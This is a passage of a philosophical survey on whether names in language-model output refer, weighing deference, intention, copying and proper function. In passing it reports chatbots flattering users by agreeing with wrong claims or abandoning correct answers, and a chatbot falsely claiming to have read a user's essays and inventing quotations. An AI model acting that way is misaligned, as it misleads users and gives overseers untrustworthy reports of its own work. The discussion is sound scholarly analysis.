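Koch can account for this case, because he allows that a chatbot can take over a name's reference from a user's message for the length of a chat. Here the user gave the name a new reference, and the model follows her usage. It may well have learned to do so in pre-training. The corpus presumably contains many stories and letters in which a dog or a horse has a famous person's name, and a model that kept predicting battles and treaties after "Napoleon" would have a high loss on them. But then the model follows the usage in its current input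 rather than the usage in most of its training texts, so Koch's "source" has to include that input.

Stone and Stojnić would say that the aardvark's name is a new word with the same spelling as the emperor's, so nobody has changed the use of the emperor's name. They think speakers store the two names separately, as they do the two words "racket". As evidence they offer the sentence "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath", which we cannot read as being about the emperor in the first half and the aardvark in the second. If they are right, Koch can say that a model never misuses the old name, because a different reference means a different word. But he then has to explain what makes a particular output a use of one word and not the other, and the general fact that training preserves usage does not explain that.

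A user can also leave the choice of name to the model. Suppose she asks it to name her new aardvark and write a sign for the gate, and it writes "Please do not feed Napoleon". The sign is about the aardvark. Neither the user nor anyone in the corpus had used the name for this animal, so if anything did what Kripke's aardvark owner does, it was the model. One could object that the name has no bearer until the user accepts it, but she asked for a finished sign and left the naming to the model, much as parents might let a grandmother name the baby.

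In a similar real case, Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to give a historical figure a new name and describe him. It described "Marion Starlight", who had written a pamphlet against the French monarchy, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. As Stone and Stojnić report, Lederman and Mahowald thought the new name referred to Robespierre, and that it could do so only if GPT-4 intended it to. Stone and Stojnić reply by imagining a friend who plays the same game and means to describe the politician Paul Barras, but misremembers the history. They say the friend's text is still about Robespierre, despite that intention. Whoever is right about the intention, continuity with earlier uses cannot explain what "Marion Starlight" refers to, because the name had no earlier uses.

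Koch might answer that he meant to exclude only intentional departures, which a model without intentions cannot make. That is true, but it does not show that the model's words refer. Koch opens with a random letter generator that happens to produce "Kripke was a philosopher", and he says that its output is not a sentence of English. The generator cannot intentionally deviate from anyone's usage either. The argument that a model's words refer therefore has to rest on the tracking disposition, and the same disposition lets a model take up new uses of old names.

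### What post-training rewards

Koch's guarantee depends on pre-training, but people use models whose weights have changed since then. In instruction training, the first of the later stages, developers usually keep the same kind of loss and apply it to sample answers. The model is still corrected toward text, though a much smaller and more selective body of it. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, no source text enters the calculation. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more probable.

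When the scores come from human feedback, developers first train a second system, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Stone and Stojnić stress that a reward model is not guaranteed to consistently favour texts that express any particular content. It could simply favour certain words. They imagine a flattering chatbot whose user asks which of two claims is right and adds that he thinks it is the first. If the second is right, the chatbot answers "Yes, it's" and then names the second. Because it was rewarded for saying "yes", the chatbot no longer uses the word in the normal way.

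Something similar could happen to a name. Suppose developers reward a model for solving mathematical problems and check only the final answer. In its working, the model might come to use "Peano" as shorthand for a proof trick. As long as the answers were right, the reward would not restore the name's old use. This is only a possibility, and developers often limit such drift by penalising outputs that the model would have given a low probability before this stage. But the possibility shows that a guarantee about pre-training does not automatically extend to the finished model.

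Post-training can also support ordinary reference. People who judge a model's answers understand names in the usual way, and they will mark down an answer about aardvarks if they asked about Napoleon's exile. Their judgements therefore tend to keep familiar names referring to their usual bearers in the answers they read. This support is weakest where a program checks the result and nobody reads the text.

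### From a guarantee to a default

Koch could give up the guarantee and say that a name in a model's output refers to what it referred to in the corpus unless an instruction, a fresh act of naming, or a change during post-training has given it a new use. He would lose little that he needs, since he concludes only that "a good case can be made" for reference in models. A substitute for the intention need not be infallible, as the Madagascar case showed, and intentions do not guarantee that speakers produce the right word. In another of Stone and Stojnić's examples, someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae says "rats" by mistake, and so says something false about rats.

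A default is also more than a statistical regularity if the training process explains why it holds. The model normally uses "Peano" as the corpus does because the loss corrected it toward the corpus, and a different corpus would have led it to use the name differently. No comparable process shaped the letter generator's output. But if Koch relies on a default, he can no longer settle what a particular occurrence of a name refers to by pointing out how developers build models. He has to look at the conversation in which the name occurs, and sometimes at that model's later training.

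Koch also has to explain the exceptions, in which a name takes a new bearer. His explanation for human speakers is that a name keeps its reference until the speaker forms a conflicting intention. When a user renames her aardvark, her intention can change what the name refers to in the model's use as well. But when the model picks the name "Napoleon" for the sign on the gate, the aardvark becomes the name's new bearer without any human having decided to use it that way. So Koch needs a substitute for the conflicting intention as well as for the deferential one. If some state of a model can do what the owner's decision does, it is harder to maintain Koch's starting assumption that models have nothing like intentions.

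## The view that the disposition is itself an intention

Koch assumes that models have no intentions and looks for something to replace intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen consider whether models need a replacement, since the intention that reference requires may be so undemanding that a model already has it.

The intention Mandelkern and Linzen call "lightweight" is implicit. A speaker somehow represents herself as part of a speech community and intends to refer in line with its past use of the word. We can credit a small child with this much, even if she could say nothing coherent about it. Mandelkern and Linzen arrive at this intention by rejecting two more demanding ones. If a speaker had to intend her word for whatever fits her main beliefs about its bearer, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel. She also doesn't have to think to herself that she is using the name for whoever her community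 uses it for, since plenty of people use names successfully without ever having thought about reference or communities.

Mandelkern and Linzen do not say whether models have the intention to defer. One reason to think they do is that people readily say a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup. Another is that a model may have to learn to represent writers' intentions to predict what they will write next. Against this, someone might argue that intending requires consciousness, an understanding of other minds, a representation of oneself or goals of one's own, and that models lack these. Mandelkern and Linzen only warn against requiring more of models than we require of children.

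The points in the models' favour are fairly weak. We speak of models as having intentions, but we also say that a car refuses to start. And representing someone's intention is different from having it. A chess player who works out that her opponent means to attack her king does not mean to attack it herself. The comparison with children is better, but we credit a child with the implicit intention partly because of her other behaviour. A two-year-old who points at an animal and asks what it is wants an answer from the adult, and may get cross if none comes.

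Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. Most people would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. This is good evidence that someone isolated from things can still refer to them, but it doesn't show that reference is possible without intentions, because Izzy presumably wants to get out when he writes "Get me out of here!"

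So we need an account of what an intention is. Philosophers have offered several, and they differ greatly in how much they ask.

### Dispositions to defer

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in many different ways. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so, skate warily and warn other skaters. The brittleness of a glass, by contrast, shows in only one characteristic way. On an account like Ryle's, an intention to defer would be a bundle of tendencies. Luke would accept a logician's correction about who Peano was, might look the name up before using it in an essay, and would be puzzled if a friend started using "Peano" for somebody else.

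The tracking disposition provides part of this bundle, and chatbots show some of the rest. Cappelen and Dever (2025), whose book *Going Whole Hog* argues that language models have minds, describe an exchange in which ChatGPT credits *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell. When the user points out that Gareth Evans wrote it, ChatGPT acknowledges the mistake, thanks the user and revises its answer. But Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that many chatbots also retreat from correct answers when users challenge them. This looks more like flattery than deference, which involves giving way to people who know better.

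It is also unclear whose disposition the tracking is. In pre-training, the training program, not the model, compares the model's output with the text and corrects the model. A hedge tends to end up straight if a gardener clips it whenever it grows past a line, but nobody would say that the hedge intends to be straight. Someone who identifies the intention with a disposition therefore has to show that the model itself adjusts its use of a word. Once the weights are fixed, the model can do this only in response to its input within a conversation or task.

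On Eric Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism, a person has an attitude if she is close enough to the stereotype of someone who has it. When the match is partial, there may be no yes-or-no answer. A model that follows corrections but never seeks them out might be such a case. Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include dispositions to have experiences, such as surprise, which could rule models out. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) questions whether accounts of belief and desire should include such dispositions. They seem even less important for deference, because people feel nothing in particular when they use "Obama" for the man everyone else uses it for.

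Robert Audi's 1973 paper "Intending" sets a stricter condition for intention. Roughly, a person intends to do something if she believes that she will do it, or probably will, and wants to do it, with no equally strong conflicting want. So a model with an intention to defer would have to want to use names as its sources do. Pre-training penalises departures from source usage, but that doesn't show that the model wants to match it. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had offspring, yet many people don't want children. A want would show in situations that habit doesn't cover. For example, a model that came across an unfamiliar name and searched for how people use it, without having been told to, would be behaving as if it wanted to get the name right.

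Audi later distinguished having a belief from being disposed to form one. You have probably never considered whether Kripke was taller than a house cat. You would believe he was as soon as anyone asked, but until then you only have a disposition to form that belief. Intentions work similarly. A woman who decided on Monday to vote on Thursday still intends to vote while she is asleep on Tuesday night. Her neighbour, who has not thought about the election but would decide to vote if somebody mentioned it, does not yet intend to vote.

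It is unclear which of them Luke resembles. If asked whether he means the same man the article referred to, he would say "of course", but he might be forming that intention for the first time. If so, either Kripke's condition excludes many ordinary speakers or a disposition to form the intention is enough to satisfy it. One way to decide is to ask whether a state that existed before the question explains what the person does. The sleeping woman's decision will explain her trip to the polling station, but her neighbour has made no decision that could explain his.

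By this test, the model's tracking is a standing state. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a model's lasting representations are in its weights and its occurrent ones are in its activations, the temporary internal states it computes for a particular input. Whatever makes the model use "Peano" as the corpus does is in the weights before anyone asks about it. Its answer to the question would add little evidence, because it could have learned to output "of course" from people who say it. But the test does not distinguish a standing intention from a habit. A person's habit of holding a pen a certain way also exists before anyone asks about it and explains what she does.

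### What plays the part of an intention

Functionalists look for a state with the right functional role, so they can say what a habit lacks. David Lewis proposed in 1972 that we collect the platitudes of everyday psychology, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Call the whole collection T(belief, desire, intention). Lewis replaces the names of mental states with variables:

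there are states x, y and z such that T(x, y, z).

Whichever states make this sentence true, or nearly true, of a creature are its beliefs, desires and intentions, whether they are made of neurons or something else. But the sentence introduces these states together, so a creature can't have a state that plays the role of intention unless it also has states that play the roles of belief and desire.

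*AI Wellbeing* applies this idea to language agents, systems that are built around a language model and store information and plans as English text. It concludes that such systems can have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories. This conclusion would be less secure if we took the roles from the scientific study of human cognition instead of from platitudes, because the internal workings of language agents are so different from those of humans.

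*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes how a researcher might use Lewis's approach to classify a state inside a model. The researcher lists the features of beliefs, desires and intentions separately, and calls the state an intention if it has the features listed for intentions but not those listed for beliefs or desires. The paper argues that, in paradigm cases, this is difficult to do with current tools for examining models.

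When the method is applied to names, the state that makes a model use "Peano" as people do might be a belief about how they use it rather than an intention to defer. A person can have that belief without the intention. Kripke's aardvark owner, for example, knows whom people call "Napoleon" and decides not to follow them. To find an intention to defer in a model, one has to find what governs whether the model follows people's usage, and this must be something besides information about that usage.

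A language model may have something like an intention to follow ordinary usage. If a user asks a chatbot to call Paris "Berlin" for the rest of a game, it can usually comply and still say what the two names ordinarily stand for. So it can stop conforming to ordinary usage without losing its information about that usage. A functionalist could use the word "intention" for whatever normally makes the model conform and stops doing so during the game. But the model may conform only because ordinary text is the most likely text unless the input includes a request for something else.

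### Bratman's marks

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman described the role of intention in more detail. He argued that intentions are parts of plans, not just strong desires. In his view, people need plans because they have limited time and attention and cannot keep reconsidering everything.

An intention settles a question. Someone choosing between the train and the bus may lean towards the train, but she stops weighing them only when she decides. A model's output for the next word is at first only a leaning. A model asked to name an aardvark might give "Napoleon" a probability of 0.7 and "Horatio" 0.3. The software then picks one at random, using those probabilities. If it picks "Napoleon", the name becomes part of the input and the rest of the text uses it, which settles the matter for the rest of the chat. With "Peano" there was never an open question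 to settle, just as people hardly ever decide whether to use a familiar name as others do.

Intentions also resist reconsideration. A person who has decided to take the train does not reconsider each time she passes a bus stop, though she will if the trains stop running. Stability in Bratman's sense belongs to someone who could reconsider but generally doesn't, so having fixed weights is not enough to give a model this stability. It is better to look for it within a conversation, where the model's use of a name can change. A model that drops the ordinary use of "Peano" because a user proposes a game has been given a reason to do so, but one that drops it because a user wrongly insists that "Peano" is Gödel's first name has shown little resistance to reconsideration.

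Intentions also call for reasoning about means. The woman who intends to take the train has to find out when it leaves. An intention to use "George Smith" as one's source does would raise a similar problem, since many people have that name. A model that only continues text can take few steps to solve it, but a chatbot can ask which George Smith the user means, and an agent with a search tool can look it up. Such steps are the clearest sign of an intention in how models handle names. But they would also serve an intention to give the user a helpful answer, and they need not involve a separate aim of conforming to usage.

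*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for what a behaviour is for. If an agent acts to bring about an outcome, guaranteeing that outcome removes that reason for acting, so the behaviour should change. In one example, a user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 tells him to chew the aspirin if he isn't allergic to it. The researchers infer that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get an ambulance to him.

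One could adapt this test to names. Suppose developers tell a model that a program will correct any wrong name in its answer before anybody reads it. If the model had been checking names to match ordinary usage, it should now check them less. Less checking would still need careful interpretation, because text that mentions an ambulance on its way may just tend to continue differently from text that does not. No change might only mean that the model, like a careful writer, had a settled habit.

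Finally, intentions rule out conflicting options, and Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots do anything like this. On Bratman's account and similar ones, forming an intention may stop a person from even noticing a better course of action. Developers, by contrast, use reinforcement learning to make a chatbot's choices approximately optimal by the standard of a reward model. Stone and Stojnić do not see why such a process would involve commitment to any outcome.

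They show that training does not guarantee commitments, but a trained model may still have them. The model produces each word using weights shaped by earlier rewards, rather than working out the optimal answer afresh, and a person whose habits were shaped by praise can still make plans. Goldstein and Levinstein note that coding agents, systems that write and test software over many steps, often draw up an explicit list of steps and then follow it. Because such a list settles what to do next and guides the choice of means, it is a much better candidate for a Bratman-style intention than anything in the tracking disposition.

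The closest thing to deference in Bratman's theory may be a policy, his term for a general intention such as always to wear a seat belt. A person can suspend a policy on one occasion without giving it up, much as the chatbot returns to using "Paris" in the ordinary way after the game. But people usually adopt policies, and Luke never adopted one about names. If intending in Kripke's sense requires everything on Bratman's list, Luke may not intend to defer either. A defender of lightweight intentions therefore has good reason to require less than Bratman does, but weaker requirements make it harder to explain why a spell-checker does not intend to follow the dictionary.

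### New names for new things

Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson approached the mind from the position of someone interpreting another creature's behaviour. On this view, called interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system needs no particular kind of inner state and need not be conscious. According to Lederman and Mahowald, a good explanation of this kind makes predictions that are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently, and are easy to derive.

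They contrast a falling apple with a person buying coffee. "The apple wanted to reach the ground" is easy to apply but predicts very little, because the fall is our only evidence of when an apple wants to fall. "She wanted coffee" predicts that she will buy some today, that she won't want more after several cups, and that she may want some again tomorrow. Physics could in principle predict all this more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

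Lederman and Mahowald think a language model may be more like the coffee drinker. Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history. It may then output that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Saying that the model believes Lu is a professor explains these outputs in a way that lets us predict its next answer, whereas explaining them by its training data and weights does not.

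Their argument about intention relies on names that have no earlier uses, and so cannot easily get their reference from human words the way the words on a photocopy do. "Marion Starlight" is one example, but they consider another more powerful. Someone asks a model to make a new picture out of keyboard characters, name parts of it, and describe it using those names. Nobody can have used the names for those parts before, because the picture did not exist. On the usual theory, introducing a name takes an intention. If that theory is right and the names refer, then either a human supplies the intention or the model has it.

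Lederman and Mahowald consider four human sources for it:

- People rate a model's answers in post-training, but models that have not had this training also produce apparently meaningful text and could probably do the task too.
- The developers might have intended the model's words to refer, as a thermometer's makers intend its readings to stand for temperatures. But one team could build a model as a chatbot and another build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful text.
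- The user might intend the new name to refer to whatever the model describes. But a program could feed the model random prompts and hit on this one by chance, and the output would seem just as meaningful.
- A reader might supply the meaning. But if a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, a reader could learn about the weather from it, and the croak still wouldn't be the English word.

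They conclude that the examples are some evidence that models have intentions. They also have some sympathy with the reply that these new names do not refer at all.

Stone and Stojnić treat the picture as they treated "Marion Starlight", by imagining a friend whose words don't match their intention. The friend draws a rooster and a frog and writes "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant to name them the other way round. The rooster is still Ted. The example is convincing about which animal gets which name, but less convincing as an argument that naming needs no intention at all, because the friend did mean to name the two animals in the drawing.

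Coining a name is different from deferring, and in one respect the opposite, but a deferential intention can be used to coin a name. Lederman and Mahowald mention two intentions that could have given "Marion Starlight" its reference, an intention to refer to Robespierre and an intention to refer to whatever "Robespierre" refers to. The second is a deferential intention about an old name, used to create a new one. If models have intentions, the two substitutes that Koch had to find are also unnecessary, because the same kind of state can continue an old use or start a new one.

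Interpretationism gives less support to the claim that a model intends to defer when it uses a familiar name. "It uses 'Peano' as people do because it learned from what they wrote" is accurate, and about as easy to apply as "it intends to use 'Peano' as they do". Attributing an intention to defer becomes useful when it helps us correctly predict something more, such as that the model will check a doubtful name or go back and repair a misuse. Davidson would probably have demanded more. He thought that interpretation starts from things in the surroundings that speaker and interpreter both respond to, and a model that has only processed text shares no such surroundings with anyone.

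Recent evidence for the general claim is mixed. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred from a model's outputs a single quantity that they interpret as a degree of belief, then tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. It did for highly capable models, and predictability generally rose with capability. This supports attributing beliefs to models, but it supports attributing intentions only indirectly, insofar as interpretationists attribute beliefs, desires and intentions together.

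Goldstein and Levinstein find the data on action inconclusive. They cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An earlier version of ChatGPT tended to offer more as proposer after playing the other role. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, since it is natural to describe them as having beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and a current plan. But Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: users set the agents' goals; each session starts with no memory of the last; and the agents' tendencies come from pre-training, later training, developers' instructions and users' requests, with no clear order among them.

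The first two complications matter less for names than for goals in general. No user has to tell a model to use "Peano" for Peano, and the weights that make it do so persist between sessions. Many assistants now also keep notes between sessions. The third complication applies fully to names, as the example of the aardvark called Napoleon showed. A model may follow its corpus in one answer and its user in the next. Interpreters would have to find a single intention behind both answers, perhaps an intention to use each name as the people in the current conversation use it.

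### From answers to intentions

Cappelen and Dever think this approach is roundabout. They start from what anyone can observe, which is that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when you ask it for the capital of France. They argue that whatever answers questions performs speech acts, that speech acts are actions, and that whatever acts has intentions. They conclude that ChatGPT has intentions, along with knowledge, beliefs and goals. Dung and Thormann (2026) use "inflationists" for those who give mental states a key part in explaining what models can do, and cite Cappelen and Dever as crediting models with full intentional agency.

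Cappelen and Dever treat answering questions as strong evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in, so they deny that their view is a crude functionalism. If you find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, you can reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could stand there with a knife. Similarly, they argue, a philosopher does not weaken the evidence just by imagining a mindless system that behaves exactly as we do. She would have to identify a feature that explains why the imagined system has no mind, and show that language models share it.

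They are also impatient with anyone who agrees that a model answered the question but denies that it knew the answer. We judge what students know by their answers. If a model's correct answers do not come from knowledge, its consistent success is unexplained.

When the question is whether a model's words refer, the argument's starting point is disputable. Saying that ChatGPT answered "Paris" implies that the word named a city and that the sentence was about France, not just that the word appeared on the screen. Someone who doubts that a model's words refer will not accept that it answered anything, and so will not accept the inference from answer to intention. Cappelen and Dever would reply that the observation is more secure than the theories behind such doubts, and for most purposes they may be right. But then they don't need the intention to establish reference, since they assumed reference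 when they described what they observed.

The argument also yields only an intention to answer the user's question, not the intention Kripke had in mind, which is to use "Paris" as others do. That intention would have to come from a further platitude, perhaps that anyone who answers a question means its words as the questioner does. Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever do not explain what communicative intentions could be in a system whose workings we know. Cappelen and Dever may not need to explain this if the argument is purely one from evidence, but anyone who wants to identify the intention with the tracking disposition does.

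### Thermostats

A thermostat responds to the temperature somebody has set and corrects the room towards it. If a tendency to track something and be corrected towards it amounts to an intention, the thermostat seems to have one. The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Lederman and Mahowald quote on when it is legitimate to ascribe mental states to machines, was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs. Many people take such a conclusion as a sign that the reasoning behind it is mistaken.

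Dennett accepted that the thermostat lies at the bottom of a scale. As such a device gains more ways to detect and respond to heat, talk of its beliefs becomes more useful and its states become more clearly about the temperature, but there is no point at which a mind suddenly appears. Lederman and Mahowald's criteria allow a stricter reply, which is that attributing wishes to the thermostat adds nothing because an account of its switch is just as easy to use. They say something similar about ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn users' sentences into questions. Someone might talk to it for an hour and become convinced that it had a mind, but a description of its rules would predict its mistakes better than the assumption that it had one.

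This probably means that interpretationism does not imply that thermostats have intentions. But it does not defend the claim that the tracking disposition is an intention, because a creature that has intentions can also contain thermostat-like mechanisms. Lederman and Mahowald point out that beliefs and desires do not explain why people shiver or digest. So even if a model intends to finish a piece of software, its use of "Peano" for Peano might still be more like shivering. Anyone who argues that the disposition is an intention has to show that the model's use of names, unlike a person's shivering, depends on beliefs and aims.

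Some writers think that the whole exercise assumes too much about models from the start. *Does ChatGPT refer?* (2025) denies that ChatGPT has even a remote, general intention to refer, and compares finding messages in its answers to finding them in the livers of sheep. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it implausible that models have the intentions that literal meaning requires. But the comparison with livers is unfair to the interpretationist, because predictions based on livers are no better than chance, whereas supposing that a model believes Lu to be a professor helps a good deal in predicting what it will output next.

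### Knowing what one is doing

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives the sceptic a more definite objection than the suspicion that the view is too lenient. For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why?", asked to learn the agent's reasons, applies to it. The question does not apply if the agent can honestly say "I wasn't aware I was doing that". Someone who is sawing a plank on purpose does not need to watch her hands to know that she is sawing it. A tendency that an optimiser has built into a model's weights need not involve such knowledge.

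When asked why it used "Peano", a chatbot may reply, as a child would, that this is the man's name, but there is reason to doubt that such replies express knowledge of what the system is doing. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation from 2025 in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays. It replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines that she had not written, but it had not retrieved the essays. This shows that a system can give a fluent account of doing something it is not doing, though one conversation with an older system doesn't show that no model could have Anscombe's kind of knowledge.

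Davidson thought that Anscombe's requirement was too strong even for people. A man pressing hard with his pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is coming through, but if it is, he is making it intentionally. A defender of Anscombe can reply that the man still knows what he is trying to do. Children are a more serious problem for the sceptic than he is only if they lack this knowledge too, and a child who says "because that's his name" seems to have some of it.

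Applying Anscombe's test to a model is circular in the same way as Cappelen and Dever's argument. We can count "that's his name" as a reply to "Why?" only if the model's words already mean what they ordinarily do. So the test cannot establish that a model has the intention that would give its words their reference.

Another of Anscombe's ideas avoids the circle, because it concerns how a mismatch is corrected. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. If the man's list says butter and he has bought margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he corrects it by changing what is in the basket. If the detective has written "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective corrects the record.

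We can't tell from pre-training whether the model is more like the detective or the shopper. We can treat its output as a prediction of what a writer put next, which training corrects to fit the facts, like the detective's record. We can also treat the same output as a use of the word "Peano", which training brings into line with source usage, like the contents of the shopper's basket. We can distinguish the two once the weights are fixed and a model can act over many steps. Suppose an agent has been using "Peano" in its notes as shorthand for a proof trick and then comes across the ordinary use. If it only adds a note that other people use the name for a mathematician, it is acting like the detective. The case for an intention to defer is much stronger if it goes back and changes its own use without being asked, as the shopper would.

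## The view that copying or proper function is enough

Several philosophers think that a name in a language model's output refers because of where the word came from or what it is for, so the model needs neither an intention to defer nor a substitute for one. In this respect they think the model is like a photocopier, which has neither, though the names on its copies refer. The photocopier is not an exception to Kripke's condition, because the condition applies to people who join a chain of speakers, and a photocopier does not join one.

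Lederman and Mahowald developed one such account to see how far they could defend *bibliotechnism*, the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If this view is right, any meaning in a model's output must derive from what people wrote. Lederman and Mahowald therefore distinguish *basic reference*, which a word has when an agent directly produces it, from *derivative reference*, which an occurrence has because it comes from other occurrences that refer.

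### From photocopies to sentences nobody wrote

Suppose a page of a Shakespeare biography flies into a malfunctioning photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name "Shakespeare" on each copy still refers to the poet. So a copied name can refer without anyone supervising the copying, as long as the right kind of causal chain leads back to a word that an agent wrote. Names also refer in the output of a program that chooses each word by finding the previous 999 words in its corpus and checking what came next. A passage that long will hardly ever occur twice with different continuations, so the program just copies its corpus.

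A much cruder program repeatedly picks an occurrence of a word at random and copies it. If it outputs "Shakespeare", Lederman and Mahowald say, the word refers to the poet, because the program copied it from an occurrence that did. Most of its output is gibberish. If it happens to output "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that each word has a meaning but the sentence has none. The words are in that order by chance, as when the wind blows sand into the shape of a sentence.

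One can see what is missing by comparing how different programs arrive at the probability of "Shakespeare wrote plays":

- **Single words:** p(Shakespeare) × p(wrote) × p(plays)
- **Pairs of words:** p(Shakespeare) × p(wrote | Shakespeare) × p(plays | wrote)
- **A language model:** p(Shakespeare) × p(wrote | Shakespeare) × p(plays | Shakespeare, wrote)

In the program that uses pairs, "plays" depends on "Shakespeare" only through "wrote", so the program would be just as likely to output "plays" after "Microsoft wrote". Lederman and Mahowald allow that short phrases from such a program may be meaningful, but they think its longer sentences probably aren't, because nothing connects all the parts.

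Next they consider a program that takes a sentence and replaces each name in it with one drawn at random from its corpus. Given the sentence about Shakespeare's birth, it might output "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever written this, but it is plainly false, and so it is meaningful. Although the name and the rest of the sentence have different histories, the whole has a meaning because the program reliably keeps the original sentence's grammatical structure.

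Lederman and Mahowald call this *causal sensitivity* to a feature of the source, and they offer a rough test for it. Take some property P:

1. If the source text had P, would the model reliably produce outputs that have P?
2. If the source text lacked P, would the model reliably produce outputs that lack P?

For a modern model, they need a property that would make the words of a new sentence belong together, and they choose *intelligibility*. A string is intelligible in a language if someone could understand an occurrence of it in line with the language's conventions. Grammaticality isn't enough, because replacing words with others of the same grammatical category can produce nonsense such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Modern models seem to pass both parts of the test, since their output is overwhelmingly intelligible and they would output gibberish if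 developers trained them on it. An intelligible string can be false, so a model that outputs "Shakespeare was born in 2023" has still produced a meaningful sentence.

Another advantage of intelligibility is that we can check whether a model's output is intelligible without first deciding whether it means anything, since even ant tracks in the shape of a sentence are intelligible. But for the same reason, passing the test can't be enough for meaning. A program could store a list of English-looking sentences that all came from a random letter generator, and print one of them if its corpus is intelligible and gibberish if not. It would pass both parts of the test, although its sentences owe nothing to the words in the corpus. Lederman and Mahowald can exclude this case, since they say that the test is only rough and also require each word to be a copy of a word in the corpus. They would need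 the same requirement to answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of a community that writes the same strings as English speakers but means other things by them.

So a lot depends on whether a modern model copies words. Lederman and Mahowald put "copied" in quotation marks, with good reason. The program that picks words at random copies a particular occurrence of "Shakespeare", but when a language model outputs "Peano", no single occurrence in the corpus is the original. The model may assemble the name from two fragments, neither of which names anybody. The output is connected to the corpus through training. Many occurrences of "Peano" adjusted the model's weights, and without those adjustments the model would not have put the fragments together there.

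This connection is the tracking disposition. Lederman and Mahowald could accept that a model's copying depends on it, because the low-level mechanism doesn't matter to their account. They point out that a photocopier copies words even though it responds only to ink. But their account needs only the first part of the tracking disposition, that the model's use of a word varies with source usage. The second part, correction toward the source, matters only because developers use it to produce that variation. The account also doesn't extend to newly coined names, which have no originals.

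### Consumers of a language

Jessica Pepp, who wrote *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), has a more general reason to think that a word's meaning need not come from whoever produces it. In her talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, she borrows a distinction from the philosopher David Kaplan. According to *subjectivist* semantics, people's beliefs and intentions give meaning to the words they produce. According to *consumerist* semantics, words get their meaning from the language they belong to, whatever their users believe or intend. Pepp thinks that human language is meaningful in both ways and the output of language models only in the consumerist way. She argues that people who call the meaning of that output an illusion have considered only the subjectivist way.

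Her distinction explains why a model's words could have semantic reference even if nobody meant anything by them, but not why a model is a consumer of English and the wind is not. Kaplan himself thought that a consumer still needs an intention, though only the intention to use a word with the meaning it already has. That is very close to Kripke's deferential intention. If models have no intentions, something else must make their output English rather than something that only looks like English. The obvious candidate is the output's dependence on English text.

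Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also treats models as consumers, but in a sense taken from Gareth Evans. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans described a *naming practice*, in which a community associates a body of information with a name. Producers can add to this information because they deal with the name's bearer directly and can recognise him. Consumers only take the information in and pass it on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we still use it in the fullest sense. The practice can be about Aristotle even if much of its information is wrong.

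Grindrod thinks language models are consumers of every name they use. As evidence that they have taken in information about a name's bearer, he points out that they can answer questions about the bearer and rephrase or expand on their answers. He also cites promising results from models as old as BERT and GPT-2 on the task of working out what kind of thing a name refers to, for example that "Barbara" in a sentence names a person and "NHS" an organisation. A sceptic might reply that a model stores only the probabilities of words. Grindrod answers that these probabilities may depend on facts about what the words mean, if those facts affect where people use the words.

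On this account, the tracking disposition is how a model acquires the information and keeps it consistent with the community's. But having the information is not enough to take part in the practice, as Kripke's aardvark owner shows. Evans required a speaker to show an intention to take part in one particular naming practice, and Grindrod drops this requirement so that the account can include models. He suggests that later events, such as how the conversation continues, could settle which practice a speaker was following. That might work for the aardvark owner, whose next remark will probably show that he means his pet, but it makes a name's reference depend on what happens after the speaker uses it.

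### What a word is for

Grindrod's other proposal requires even less of the model. It comes from Ruth Millikan, who explains meaning by what words are for. A thing's *proper function* is what its ancestors did that explains why more things of its kind exist. A heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners survive and reproduce. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function, which is why it counts as diseased.

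Millikan thinks words have functions for a similar reason. Speakers keep using a word in a certain way because hearers respond to it in a way that benefits both sides, and hearers keep responding because speakers use it that way. She calls the result a *stabilising function*. For example, the function of declarative sentences is to give hearers true beliefs. A declarative sentence that nobody believes still has that function, because the function depends on the history of such sentences.

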